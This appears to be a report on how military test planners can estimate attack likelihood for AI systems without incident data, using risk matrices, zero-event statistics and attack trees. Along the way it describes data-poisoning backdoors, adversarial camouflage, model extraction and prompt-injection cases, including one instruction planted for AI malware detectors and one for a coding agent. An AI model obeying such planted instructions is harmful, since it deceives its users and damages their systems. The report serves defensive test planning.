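# Estimating the likelihood of attacks on military AI when there are no incident data

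## Why test planners need a likelihood and have no frequency to draw on

Armed forces use machine learning to pick out vehicles in drone video, sort intercepted messages and steer unmanned craft. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model reproduces the patterns in a large set of examples. This gives an enemy more ways to attack than older software did. An attacker can tamper with the examples, copy the parameters or alter the model's inputs in service, and can still break into the surrounding computers in the usual ways.

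Before such a system enters service, test planners decide which attacks a red team (a group authorised to attack a system to test it) will try. There is never time to try them all, so planners rank the possible attacks by how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. They can work out the harm from the mission, but likelihood is harder to estimate. An insurer can estimate the likelihood of a house fire by counting past fires, but the public record of attacks on military AI is too thin for that. Planners must instead rely on expert judgment, intelligence about the adversary, analogies to past cyber campaigns, and the resources an attack has been shown to require.

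### The main attacks

Poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Suppose an army trains a vehicle recogniser partly on pictures from the open web. An adversary posts pictures of its own tanks online, all marked with the same stripe and labelled as lorries. The recogniser then works normally except on vehicles with that stripe. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), written for the people who secure the department's AI systems, lists three forms of poisoning: adding data to the original set, changing the inputs or labels already in it, and corrupting the learning process or the model itself. Including corruption of the model is a broad use of the word, which more commonly refers to the data alone.

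Evasion means altering a deployed model's input so that it makes a mistake. For example, a crew paints a pattern on the roof of a missile launcher, and the recogniser on a drone overhead classifies the launcher as farm machinery. The crew needs paint and some idea of how the model responds to it, but no access to a network.

In model theft, which DoD calls model extraction, the attacker copies the model, either by taking the file or by sending the model many inputs and training a substitute on its answers. The attacker can then use the copy to prepare an evasion attack. For example, soldiers who recover a crashed drone might pull the recogniser out of its memory and test paint patterns on the copy in a laboratory until one works.

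In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, an enemy could leave a document on a laptop it expects to lose, with a line telling any AI assistant to omit a particular brigade from its summary. An analyst who relies on the assistant would then never learn of the brigade. DoD lists "injection attacks" in general among the threats to both the infrastructure developers use to build AI systems and the systems in use.

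An attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to break into the software around the model. For example, malware on a maintenance laptop can change the surveillance data stored aboard an unmanned aircraft, so that the ground station relies on false data. The *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), gives this as an example of an attack worth testing.

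These attacks require very different things of an adversary. Someone who poisons training data has to reach it, perhaps years before the attack takes effect, while someone who paints a vehicle has to be on the battlefield on the day. A planner needs a common scale to compare them.

### How US programmes rank attacks

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (DoW Manual 5000.103), which took effect on 25 February 2026, sets the rules for testing during development. It covers every system in the department, from early prototypes to modified equipment already in service. Each programme sets up a cyber working group, which must carry out a mission-based cyber risk assessment. This is a repeated analysis that identifies, estimates and prioritises the risks that cyber events pose to the missions a system supports.

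The Department of War requires this assessment to use, at least, the system's design and critical functions, its attack surface (the points at which an attacker could get at it), its known vulnerabilities, earlier test results, and one or more mission scenarios. It also requires current threat intelligence on the adversary's capability, tactics and intent. The group must then analyse attack paths, assess the risk of each fault or exploit for the chosen mission, and hold a wargame with operators, design engineers and people who can play the attacker. This work produces attack scenarios, a prioritised list of potential vulnerabilities, and recommendations for testing.

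The ranking matters because some test teams and facilities are scarce. Under the manual, planners state in their test strategy which "low-supply but high-demand" teams and facilities they need. Test plans must also account for an adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action". Planners can argue about danger from the mission alone, but "most likely" requires a judgment about the adversary, and the Department of War's requirements for the assessment include no likelihood scale. The guidance on AI is brief. One row in a table of attack-surface elements lists poisoned training data and model parameters, altered analytics and model extraction for the working group to consider, without indicating which deserves the most effort.

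Test planners cannot choose which attacks to test by impact alone, because many attacks on a military system would do great damage. The Department of War's table-top guide gives a notional scale of mission impact from 1 to 5. A delay of more than two and a half hours scores 5, as does a total loss of function or the loss of classified data. Many attacks on a surveillance drone could ground it for an afternoon, which would also score 5. When many attacks share the top score, planners still need to estimate how likely each one is to decide which to test.

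A five-by-five risk matrix is the usual way to show the two judgments together. Likelihood is on the vertical axis, impact is on the horizontal axis, and each attack goes in the cell where its two scores meet. The Department of War takes its matrix from Special Publication 800-30, the risk assessment guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and adds colours. Such matrices have faults, which matter once planners use them to choose tests, but the likelihood scores present a more basic difficulty.

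### What the likelihood score measures

The cyber table top, which the manual cites as an example, is one accepted way to carry out a mission-based cyber risk assessment. In this paper exercise, an operational team plans a realistic mission with the system, a cyber opposing force plans attacks to stop the mission, and a control team runs the event and leads the analysis afterwards.

The opposing-force lead proposes a method for scoring likelihood, usually from 1 to 5, and the control team approves it before the exercise. In the Department of War's example rubric, the score depends on the attack's cost or level of effort and its chance of success. The opposing force applies the rubric to each attack it has devised. When it presents the attacks, the operational team may point out a safeguard or a likely response by defenders, and the score may go up or down. After the exercise, the opposing-force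 lead assigns a number and explains the reasoning for both factors in more than a single word such as "easy" or "moderate". The score can also be adjusted for the difficulty of gaining access, since an attack that is simple from inside the network may require access that is hard to get. Analysts then meet to accept or change each score and record why.

This scale measures the technical feasibility of an attack. The Department of War states that the number is neither an assessment of the adversary's intent to carry out the attack nor the probability of attack, so a 5 does not mean that the attack will probably happen. In one worked reading of the matrix, an attack "is likely to work" assuming the adversary has already gained a presence on the network. The score does not cover whether the adversary has done so or wants to.

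Two terms keep the matter straight. The attempt probability is the chance that an adversary tries a given attack within a stated period. The success probability is the chance that the attack, once tried, gains access and has its intended effect. If an adversary tries an attack at most once in the period, then

chance of a successful attack = attempt probability × success probability.

This example uses invented figures for two attacks on the same drone. Both are cheap and would work six times in ten, so both score 4. The first is a painted pattern. The enemy's troops already camouflage their equipment, and there is an even chance that they will try it within the year. The second is a prompt injection aimed at an obscure tool that summarises maintenance logs, and there is a one in a hundred chance that anyone will try it. The chance of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the paint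 and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 for the injection. A successful paint attack is therefore fifty times as likely as a successful injection, but the matrix puts both in the same row.

Under NIST Special Publication 800-30, an assessor separately judges how likely an adversary is to initiate an attack and how likely the attack, once begun, is to have an adverse effect, then combines the two judgments into an overall likelihood. The Department of War describes the table top as consistent with the NIST publication and borrows its matrix, but the score that a table top normally puts on the vertical axis covers little besides the second judgment. Cost does bear on the first judgment, since an adversary will presumably try cheap attacks more readily than expensive ones, but an assessor has to make and defend that inference.

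The exercise usually leaves intent out of its score. This is deliberate, and there is a decent case for it. The Department of War observes that enemy intentions are hard to determine, and it would rather have the exercise find what an opposing force could hit than dwell on what analysts believe a particular adversary is targeting. That makes good sense for an engineer repairing a design, who has to fix a vulnerability whoever might exploit it, but less sense for a planner dividing up a few weeks of red-team time. Under the same guide, test resources go to actions for which there is an exploitable vulnerability and a threat with both "the capability and intent". The guide's general formula also makes likelihood a function of threat and vulnerability, and lists motive as part of threat, but participants typically don't assess the threat part.

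When a programme has dedicated intelligence support, the Department of War wants intelligence experts to take part in the analysis and allows their assessment to raise or lower the score. If time is short or intelligence is lacking, the team may instead assume a capable adversary. One suggested wording is an actor "with nation-state resourcing, basic system knowledge, and supply chain access".

This assumption is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help estimate the probability of an attempt, and it tends to narrow the differences between attacks in the ranking. If the assumed attacker already has a state's budget and a foothold in the supply chain, expensive attacks and attacks through suppliers no longer look difficult. The scores also depend on how the assumption is worded. The wording above gives the adversary basic knowledge of the system, but elsewhere the guide suggests assuming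 expert knowledge. An attack that depends on knowing the layout of a proprietary data link could score a 2 under one assumption and a 4 under the other, even though the facts are the same.

The Department of War warns that generalised intelligence briefs may not be very useful, because they will not cover the adversary's future capabilities and may not bear directly on the system in question. It advises programmes to describe the technology, architecture and mission when they request intelligence, and to ask early, because a question about a particular platform usually requires the intelligence agency to start new work.

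Testing can show whether an attack would succeed, but not whether a foreign military intends to try it. The Department of War considers testing the most effective way to resolve uncertainty in the findings of a tabletop exercise, and for the probability of success that must be right, because a red team can carry out the attack and observe the result.

### Why there is no frequency

A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, such as attacks per fielded system per year. With a good base rate, the planner could skip much of the argument over intent, because the count would already include the adversary's past choices. Calculating one requires a count of attacks and a count of system-years, and both are scarce for military AI.

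The simpler problem is a lack of exposure. Planners want the estimate during development, before the system has spent any time in service. The Department of War suggests holding a table top as early as the period before Milestone A, the first major decision point for a large acquisition programme. The design may be so immature then that the team has to write stand-in documents for it. Few comparable AI systems have been in service for long, so they provide little exposure data either.

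Both attackers and defenders have reasons to hide the number of attacks. Attackers benefit from staying covert for as long as possible. Defenders classify what they learn, usually including the detailed findings of tabletop exercises. The Department of War wants programmes to share sanitised attack scenarios through a common library on a secret network, but in March 2026 it was still working out how to build one. The library would in any case hold attacks devised by exercise teams, so even a complete count could not be used to estimate how often adversaries carry them out.

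Some attacks also go unrecognised. The Department of War notes that an attacker may imitate the signs of a malfunction so well that maintainers cannot tell the difference. Machine learning makes this worse because models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. They become less accurate as conditions depart from their training data, and they misread unusual scenes. When a recogniser mistakes a launcher for a tractor, the cause may be paint, poisoned data or a bad camera angle, and the crew may have no means of telling which. DoD cautions that a vulnerability planted through poisoned data may be hard to detect and takes effect only later, when the attacker's trigger appears. It relies on monitoring to catch departures from trained behaviour. In certain cases, though, it lets the officials who authorise a system accept the risk of leaving it unmonitored if they document their reasons,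 and there will be no reports of attacks from such a system.

Even if someone obtained a count despite these obstacles, it would describe systems that have since changed. DoD expects AI systems to keep changing while in operation, as developers update the training data, add models or switch to a different technical approach. It also notes that when an organisation stops a model's learning affects how an attacker can reach it. If last year's recogniser was trained once on a closed set of images and this year's retrains every month on pictures from the field, last year's attack rate may be a poor guide to this year's.

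Attackers also change. According to the Department of War, portable USB drives came up in early table tops as a threat that nobody had considered before, so a list of past attack frequencies compiled a year earlier would not have included them.

### What the AI-specific guidance adds

If an official method existed for estimating the likelihood of attacks on AI, DoD's July 2025 tailoring guide would be a natural place for it. The guide matches threats to safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life. For systems in use, it lists 23 threat vectors, including evasion, model extraction, denial of service and flooding the system with junk data. It then provides long tables of security controls for the infrastructure and the model, and one of these controls is to perform a risk assessment.

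The DoD document does not explain how the risk assessment should arrive at a likelihood. Its tables of threats for design, development and use pair each group of threats with mitigations, but they have no column for likelihood and do not rank the entries. Each organisation also decides how much risk to tolerate. Leaving these judgements to organisations is reasonable in a document about choosing safeguards, and DoD presents the tables as a starting point, but a test planner is left with a longer list of attacks and no better idea of how to order it.

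The source of the list does not help much either. DoD draws the listed threats from ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. ATLAS combines real-world attacks with demonstrations by red teams and security groups. An entry is therefore good evidence that somebody has managed the attack, though perhaps only once or only in a laboratory. It is weak evidence of how often adversaries try the attack, and weaker still of whether they would try it on a weapon.

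### Four tests of a defensible estimate

With no incident count to check a likelihood estimate against, test planners can judge it by asking four questions. Can a reader trace it to evidence? Does its method have a scored track record, meaning past estimates that were compared with what then happened? Would other assessors with the same material reach a similar number? Does the number still hold when the adversary reacts to the defender's actions? The table-top score shows how these questions work in practice.

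The Department of War's approach makes scores easy to trace. Each attack has its own identifier, and the opposing-force lead records the reasoning in enough detail for a tester to follow, including whatever raised or lowered the score. Someone who disagrees with a score of 4 can find the assumption they dispute.

Likelihood scores have little track record to examine. Forecasters earn trust through calibration, the agreement between their stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on about three in ten of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, those forecasts were well calibrated. A likelihood score of 4 specifies no event or period, so later events cannot prove it wrong. Red-team tests can check the part of the score that concerns whether an attack would succeed. If a red team tries twenty attacks that scored 4 and only five work, the rubric overestimates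 the chance of success. But the score does not include the probability that someone will attempt the attack, which is what planners most lack.

Assessors may well disagree about the likelihood of the same attack, although a written rubric should make their scores more consistent. The Department of War concedes that the likelihood factor can be subjective and that it depends heavily on the opposing force's expertise and on incomplete intelligence. The procedure also makes disagreement hard to detect, because the opposing-force lead proposes the scoring method, sits on the control team that approves it and then assigns the scores, and the analysts who review them start from the numbers already in the table. If two separate teams scored the same attacks without seeing each other's results, the comparison would show how much the scores depend on who assigns them.

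The exercise mostly leaves out the adversary's reaction. The Department of War describes it as "not a typical wargame with moves and countermoves". One strength of a feasibility score is that it stays accurate when an adversary merely changes its mind. But if a programme secures its training data so well that poisoning becomes hopeless, an adversary that still wants the recogniser to fail will turn to evasion, such as using paint to fool it. The feasibility score for evasion stays the same even though an attempt is now more likely.

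## What a record of zero known attacks can and cannot show

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is the natural place to look for past attacks on AI. Its July 2026 release contains 68 case studies, of which MITRE classes 50 as exercises (demonstrations by researchers or red teams) and 18 as incidents. Most of the incidents involve real attackers, and the targets include a Microsoft chatbot, a Shanghai tax office and a widely used software library. None of the 68 involved an attack on an AI model in military service.

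In July 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, malware that a Russian state-backed group had sent to Ukraine's security and defence sector. Once on a computer, the malware used a language model to write the commands it needed, then collected files to steal. The attackers used AI as a tool against ordinary computers, so the incident provides little evidence about attacks on military AI, though it could be mistaken for one.

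Other sources have the same gap. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but none of its four main cases is an attack on a military system. The cases are the Microsoft chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image collection, a Russian-linked network that seeds the open web with false content, and a research study on drug dosing. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes real attacks that include more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and a counterfeit component for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. MITRE's case studies also cite four entries in the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection of harms involving AI, and all four concern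 civilian products.

As of late 2026, these sources contain no confirmed attack or attempted attack on a fielded military model. They do not cover every news report from the front, and they cannot cover classified files.

There is also little reason to expect a military case to appear in ATLAS. MITRE names a reporter for 17 of the 18 incidents. Sixteen of these reporters are companies or software projects, and the other is Ukraine's computer emergency response team, so none is an armed force. Even civilian cases can take years to be added. A security firm's researchers found altered logos in the logs of a phishing detector in December 2022, and MITRE added the case in September 2025.

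If attacks rarely become public, having no known cases is weak evidence that none happened. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that some state attacked a fielded military model in the past three years, and a 5% chance that such an attack would have become public. The lack of a public case should lower the 30% only to about 29%. If half of such attacks became public, the estimate would fall to about 18%.

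A planner also cannot infer a trend in attacks from the size of the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent phase of work added more than 20 case studies and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. All five cases that MITRE added in July 2026 were exercises, and four dated from 2025. The total grows with contributors' effort, whatever attackers are doing. However, ATLAS labels each technique "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", and users can now filter by that label, which helps a planner separate techniques that real attackers have used from those that are only theoretical.

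### What belongs in the count

A laboratory demonstration is not an attempt by an adversary, and it may not be good evidence that the attack would work in the field. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, finds that published attacks assume unimpeded access to the model, which the normal protections on Air Force systems would probably deny, and that researchers' standard datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks. In a programme description reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), DARPA, the US military's research agency, similarly cautions that researchers typically test attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

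However, as the National Academies point out, an attack developed on an accessible model sometimes works on a different one, so denying access to the real model is not a complete defence.

Real attacks on civilian AI show that people will attack AI when it pays, often by simple means. In the Shanghai case, two fraudsters animated photographs of faces to get past a recognition system and collected $77 million. In California, a man photographed himself in wigs to match forged driving licences and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments. But we can't use these cases to estimate how often a foreign army would attack military AI, because an army has different reasons to attack or wait.

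Battlefield deception is harder to classify. An inflatable missile launcher may fool a recogniser, but soldiers would have used it against human observers anyway. Jamming may make a drone useless by cutting its radio link, without affecting its model. A planner who counts every camouflage net as an evasion attack will find many thousands of past attacks, while one who counts only patterns designed against a model will find none, partly because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a pattern was meant to fool a model.

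Ordinary deception may be a more serious threat to military AI than attacks designed against its models. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* concludes that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Such attacks demand a lot of knowledge, and established techniques can be cheaper and more effective. Models could therefore be deceived often even when there is no record of an attack designed against them. Before they start, planners should write down whether they are counting designed attacks or ordinary deception.

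### What zero attacks in 120 system-years implies

A programme with systems already in service has an advantage over the public catalogues because it knows its exposure. Suppose an air force has operated 40 surveillance drones for three years and has detected no attack on their recognisers. That is 40 × 3 = 120 system-years of exposure. The observed attack rate is zero, but a true rate well above zero could produce the same record by chance.

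The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant rate. If attacks occur at a rate of λ per system-year, the chance of seeing none in n system-years is

P(0) = e^(−λn).

To find an upper bound, look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the drones it gives 3/120 = 0.025, or 2.5% per system per year. At that rate the fleet of 40 would suffer one attack a year on average, but it would still have a 5% chance of going three years without one.

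This is a 95% upper bound, but that does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it. For a probability of that kind, the analyst needs a prior, a distribution that describes what rates seemed plausible before the data came in. A common choice for someone with little to go on is the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson rate is proportional to 1/√λ. Multiplying it by the chance of a clean record gives

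updated distribution ∝ λ^(−1/2) × e^(−λn).

This is a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.5/n, or half an attack divided by the exposure. For the drones the mean is 0.5/120, or about 0.4% a year, and 95% of the distribution lies below 1.6%. If the analyst instead treats all rates as equally plausible at the outset, the mean becomes 1/n, or about 0.8%, so the choice of prior alone doubles the estimate.

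A planner who wants to know how high the rate could be should use the 2.5% bound. A planner comparing expected losses needs the mean, but should report the bound next to it because the bound is six times as high.

### Correcting for attacks that nobody notices

These figures assume that the air force would have noticed every attack. If it notices each one with probability d, the rate of noticed attacks is dλ, and the chance of a record with no known attacks is e^(−dλn). The 120 system-years then provide only as much evidence as 120 × d system-years with perfect detection. The upper bound becomes 3/(dn) and the Jeffreys mean becomes 0.5/(dn).

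| Share of attacks noticed | Effective system-years | Upper bound, attacks per system-year | Jeffreys mean, attacks per system-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 12 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

If the air force would notice only one attack in ten, the bound rises to 25% a year and the mean to about 4%. At the bound, the fleet would suffer ten attacks a year and the air force would miss almost all of them. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real detection probability for most military AI. Yet it affects the answer as much as the number of aircraft or the years of service do.

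### Where a strategic adversary breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes a constant rate, which suits mechanical failures better than deliberate attacks. A paint pattern or a hidden trigger loses much of its value once the defender has seen it, so an adversary may save it for a war. Hershkovitz warns that an adversary could also poison training data in advance and leave the poisoning dormant until a crisis. An air force would therefore see three quiet years whether its training data was untouched or an adversary had poisoned it and was waiting.

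Peacetime exposure is therefore a poor substitute for wartime exposure. If the drones have spent all 120 system-years on peacetime patrols, their record sets no upper limit on the rate of attack in war. If they have spent 2 of the 120 in combat, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2, or 1.5 attacks per system-year in combat, which is too high to help rank threats.

The calculation also treats the 40 drones as independent. They probably run the same recogniser, trained on the same pictures, so an adversary who poisoned those pictures once would compromise all 40. For that attack, the fleet counts as one system observed for three years, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3, or one poisoning campaign a year. The bound on how often a given drone is affected therefore rises from 2.5% a year to once a year. Counting system-years is more reasonable for painted vehicles, which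 each drone meets separately, although an enemy that finds a working pattern will presumably paint it on all its vehicles.

Of the four tests of a defensible estimate, the zero-event bound does best on traceability, because anyone can redo the division. Two assessors will get the same number if they agree on the exposure and the share of attacks that are noticed, but they may well disagree about both. The bound fails when the adversary reacts by changing tactics or holding back, because the formula has no term for either.

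### Near misses and red-team results

A near miss is an attempted attack that failed or only partly succeeded. ATLAS contains three useful civilian examples, which failed for different reasons.

The phishing sites with altered logos fooled the model that checks for brand impersonation, but other parts of the detector flagged them and could flag similar sites again. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Check Point reported malware containing a hidden instruction to AI malware detectors to declare it harmless. The instruction did not work on the models they tried, but it shows that somebody thought the idea worth testing. The following month, an intruder altered an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, adding instructions that told an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the extension four days later and identified the problem six days after that.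 Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

A planner should treat the Amazon case as almost a success for the attacker, because the intruder had gained access, reached the distribution stage, and could have corrected the typing mistake in a minute. The phishing case is better evidence that the defence works.

Near misses are most useful for estimating the attempt probability, which successful attacks alone would understate. If the drone programme had recorded five failed attempts in its 120 system-years, the estimated attempt rate would be 5/120, or about 4% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.4% to 9.7%. Unlike a record of zero, this gives a lower limit as well as an upper one. The five failures are much less useful for estimating the success probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of five failures is (1 − s)^5, which stays above 5%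 until s reaches about 45%. The programme therefore could not rule out that nearly half of future attempts would succeed.

Red-team results, by contrast, help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but not whether adversaries intend to attack. Neither a red team's attempts nor the 50 exercises in ATLAS belong in a count of attempts by adversaries. Success rates also depend on the test conditions, since a team that starts with a full copy of the model will succeed more often than an enemy who has to steal one or work from a substitute.

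### Making silence informative

The most direct improvement is to measure the share of attacks that defenders notice. A red team can stage attacks without warning the crews and count how many they report. If crews notice 2 of 20, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. For the drone fleet, the upper bound on the attack rate could then be anywhere from 8% a year to two attacks per system-year. Staging 200 attacks in the air would be expensive, but inserting altered images into recorded video would be much cheaper. If analysts caught 20 of those 200, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 15%, and the upper bound to between 17% and 40% a year. Recorded video leaves out much of what happens on a real mission, so a programme would ideally include some trials of each kind.

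Investigators also need records to examine. The phishing case was discovered because the company had kept logs, but a drone that discards its images after each flight leaves no comparable record. If the images were stored, investigators could check a random sample of the recogniser's mistakes for signs of an attack. If they checked 60 and found none caused by an attack, the rule of three would put the share of all mistakes caused by attacks below about 5%, provided their methods would detect any attack in the sample.

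To detect tampering with the model itself, Smith and Ingram recommend cryptographic checksums or digital signatures, which reveal whether a file has changed since its developer released it. A matching checksum is good evidence that nobody altered the file in transit, but it provides no evidence that the training data were clean.

Backdoors, the hidden triggers that poisoned data can plant in a model, remain the hardest case. The National Academies consider it intractable to test against every possible trigger. They recommend monitoring the running system for degraded performance, and simulating a backdoor attack to test whether the monitor detects it. Such a test would let the programme estimate the probability of detecting a backdoor once its trigger has appeared. Before the trigger appears, a poisoned model behaves normally and the monitor has nothing to detect, so a clean record is very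 weak evidence that the model has not been poisoned.

Detection speed matters as well as detection probability. RAND draws a parallel with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's radio and radar, and stresses the importance of recognising quickly that an enemy has defeated a system. If a programme takes two years to detect an attack, the last two years of its clean record should hardly count as exposure.

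Finally, programmes would have to share their results, including when they find no attacks. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense already promotes an AI Incident Sharing effort, but an attack rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone. A useful report would also give the system-years observed, the checks used, and the share of staged attacks they caught. Ten programmes with 12 effective system-years each would have 120 in total. If none had found an attack, the upper bound would return to 2.5% a year, as long as the programmes faced similar adversaries and did not all depend on the same model.

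## Stating the event and breaking it into parts

Planners have to decide what qualifies as an attack before they can count past attacks or judge how likely future ones are. "Poisoning is likely" is too vague because it doesn't specify a period or how much effect the poisoning must have. An enemy that slips ten bad pictures into a training set of a million has poisoned the data, though the model may perform exactly as before. To make a forecast that can be checked against later events, planners specify the actor, the target, the effect, a threshold for the effect and a period, and state whether they are assuming a war.

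Engineers already write risks in a similar form. MITRE's *Standard Process* for managing risk gives an example with an event that is easy to check: if a software release is more than a month late, the programme waiting for it will be delayed day for day. *Widget Deliveries Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Methodology* (Wiehe and Farnsworth, 2020), a briefing about a fictional drone-delivery company, puts a "condition" before the "if" to record what the company currently knows. It also lists preconditions that make an attack easier or harder, such as how many people can reach a control terminal. Its template has no line for the time period, but should, because an attack is more likely within ten years than within one. The Department of the Navy's *Risk Management Guide* (2026) counts time among the base components of risk, along with probability and consequence.

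### A drone and two possible attacks

From here on, this report uses one notional example, and every number in it is invented. An air force is buying a surveillance drone with an onboard model that detects vehicles in video. The drone is 24 months from entering service, and a contractor is collecting and labelling the training images. In attack A, a hostile state poisons those images so that the model fails to detect vehicles with a certain mark. In attack B, the same state's army puts patterns on its vehicles to hide them from the finished model.

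| Part of the statement | Attack A: poisoned images | Attack B: patterned vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The hostile state, or someone working for it | The hostile state's army |
| Target | The contractor's training images | The model on drones in flight |
| Effect | The model that enters service misses vehicles with the mark | The model misses vehicles with the pattern |
| Threshold | At least half of the vehicles it would detect without the mark | At least half of the vehicles it would detect without the pattern |
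| Period | The 24 months before the drone enters service | The drone's first 12 months in service |
| War | Not assumed | Assumed |

The threshold compares each marked vehicle with the same vehicle unmarked because the model will miss some unmarked vehicles too. One half is arbitrary, and a commander who can't accept losing sight of one launcher in ten would set the threshold lower, which would make both attacks more probable. Experts who assume different thresholds will give different probabilities even if they agree about the enemy.

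As the statements are written, attack A counts as successful as soon as the faulty model enters service, even if no marked vehicle ever passes beneath a drone, while attack B counts only if the army actually hides vehicles. Attack A may therefore succeed without doing any harm, and planners have to allow for that when they judge consequences.

Someone must also be able to find out whether the event happened. For B, analysts can compare recorded video with what troops later find on the ground. Poisoning may never be discovered, so the programme may have to score smaller events instead, such as whether an audit of the contractor's images finds deliberate changes.

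### Multiplying the steps

It helps to split the success probability into access and effect, since different people know about each. A security officer can judge whether an outsider could alter the contractor's images, while a machine-learning engineer is better placed to judge what the altered images would do to the model. The chance of a successful attack is then

P(attempt) × P(access | attempt) × P(effect | attempt and access),

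where the vertical bar means "given". For attack A, suppose there is a 15% chance that the state tries it, a 25% chance that an attempt gets altered images into the training set, and a 40% chance that those images then push the model past the threshold:

0.15 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

All of the inputs are uncertain. If the probability of an attempt could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40, access from 0.10 to 0.50, and effect from 0.20 to 0.60, then multiplying the three low values gives 0.1% and multiplying the three high values gives 12%, which is 120 times as high.

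For attack B, access means learning enough about the model to design a pattern, and getting patterned vehicles into the drone's view. Suppose that in a war the army attempts B with probability 0.5, gains access with probability 0.6 and passes the threshold with probability 0.2. The chance of B in a war is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6%. If there is a 5% chance of war in the drone's first year of service, and the army would not attempt B in peacetime, the overall chance of B that year is 0.05 × 6% = 0.3%.

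On these figures A is five times as likely as B. But a state preparing for war has more reason to corrupt the images beforehand. Suppose that in cases where war follows, the attempt probability for A doubles to 0.30. A then stands at 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 3% given war, against 6% for B, and the ranking reverses. (Strictly, A's 1.5% describes a period without war, and allowing for the 5% chance of war raises it to about 1.6%, which is close enough to ignore.)

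Both rankings are correct, but planners who don't state their assumption about war could reach either one from the same judgments. If the chance of war is w, A's overall probability is 1.5% × (1 − w) + 3% × w and B's is 6% × w. These are equal when w is one in three, so a planner who thinks war is less likely than that should rank A higher overall. But if the air force is buying the drone mainly for use in war, the wartime figures should be at least as prominent as the overall ones.

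Multiplication also prevents an error that risk matrices allow. Wiehe and Farnsworth score the likelihood that an attacker carries out an attack and the likelihood that the attack succeeds, each from very low to very high, and look up the combination in a grid. In their grid, a low likelihood of execution and a high likelihood of success give a moderate overall likelihood. If the labels mean the same thing throughout, the overall likelihood can't be higher than the likelihood of execution, because an attack has to be carried out to succeed. They regard all such scoring as subjective and use it only to rank risks, but this error can make the ranking wrong too. Their execution score also measures how easy access and exploitation would be, so, like the table-top score, it leaves out whether anyone intends to attack.

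### Attack trees

Most attacks can be carried out in more than one way. An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attack into steps joined by "and" and "or", with the loss at the top (the root) and the most basic steps at the bottom (the leaves). Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, works through one for a notional military drone. Its routes are conventional cyber attacks, such as breaking into the ground station or sending false messages on the drone's internal data bus, but the same method would work for an attack on an AI model.

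Bryant leaves the attempt probability to intelligence experts. He uses his tree to estimate the chance of success once an adversary has decided to attack in a particular way. For attack A, that chance would be 0.25 × 0.40 = 10%.

Where an attacker needs every step, Bryant multiplies. To send a false navigation message, the attacker must control a device on the data bus (0.01) and then get the message through (0.45), so the chance is 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045. Where any one of several routes is enough, he assumes that the routes are independent, which means that the chance of at least one working is

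1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

With two routes at 7% and 5%, for instance, this gives 1 − 0.93 × 0.95 = 11.65%.

The difficult part is finding numbers for the leaves. Bryant uses historical or design data where he has them. Where he doesn't, he uses a simple model built from a survey of experts, and he relies on direct judgment only when neither is available.

### The insider rate and its units

For the leaves that involve a traitor, Bryant starts with a count from a 2019 study by Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* identified 83 people who had removed US Defense Department material without permission, were arrested after November 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Bryant compares this with the department's military and civilian workforce, which fell from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million over the period, and puts the chance that any one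 person is such an insider at about 1 in 1,000,000. There are no reliable public data on how many spies are never caught, so he assumes as a worst case that nine in ten escape, which raises the figure to 1 in 100,000. If 200 operators have access to the drone, the chance that one of them is an insider is 200/100,000 = 0.002, and for the 50 people with access to encryption keys it is 0.0005.

Bryant gives no period for these probabilities, but the arithmetic implies one. An average workforce of about 2.6 million over 33 calendar years makes some 86 million person-years, and

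83 / (33 × 2,600,000) ≈ 0.97 per million person-years.

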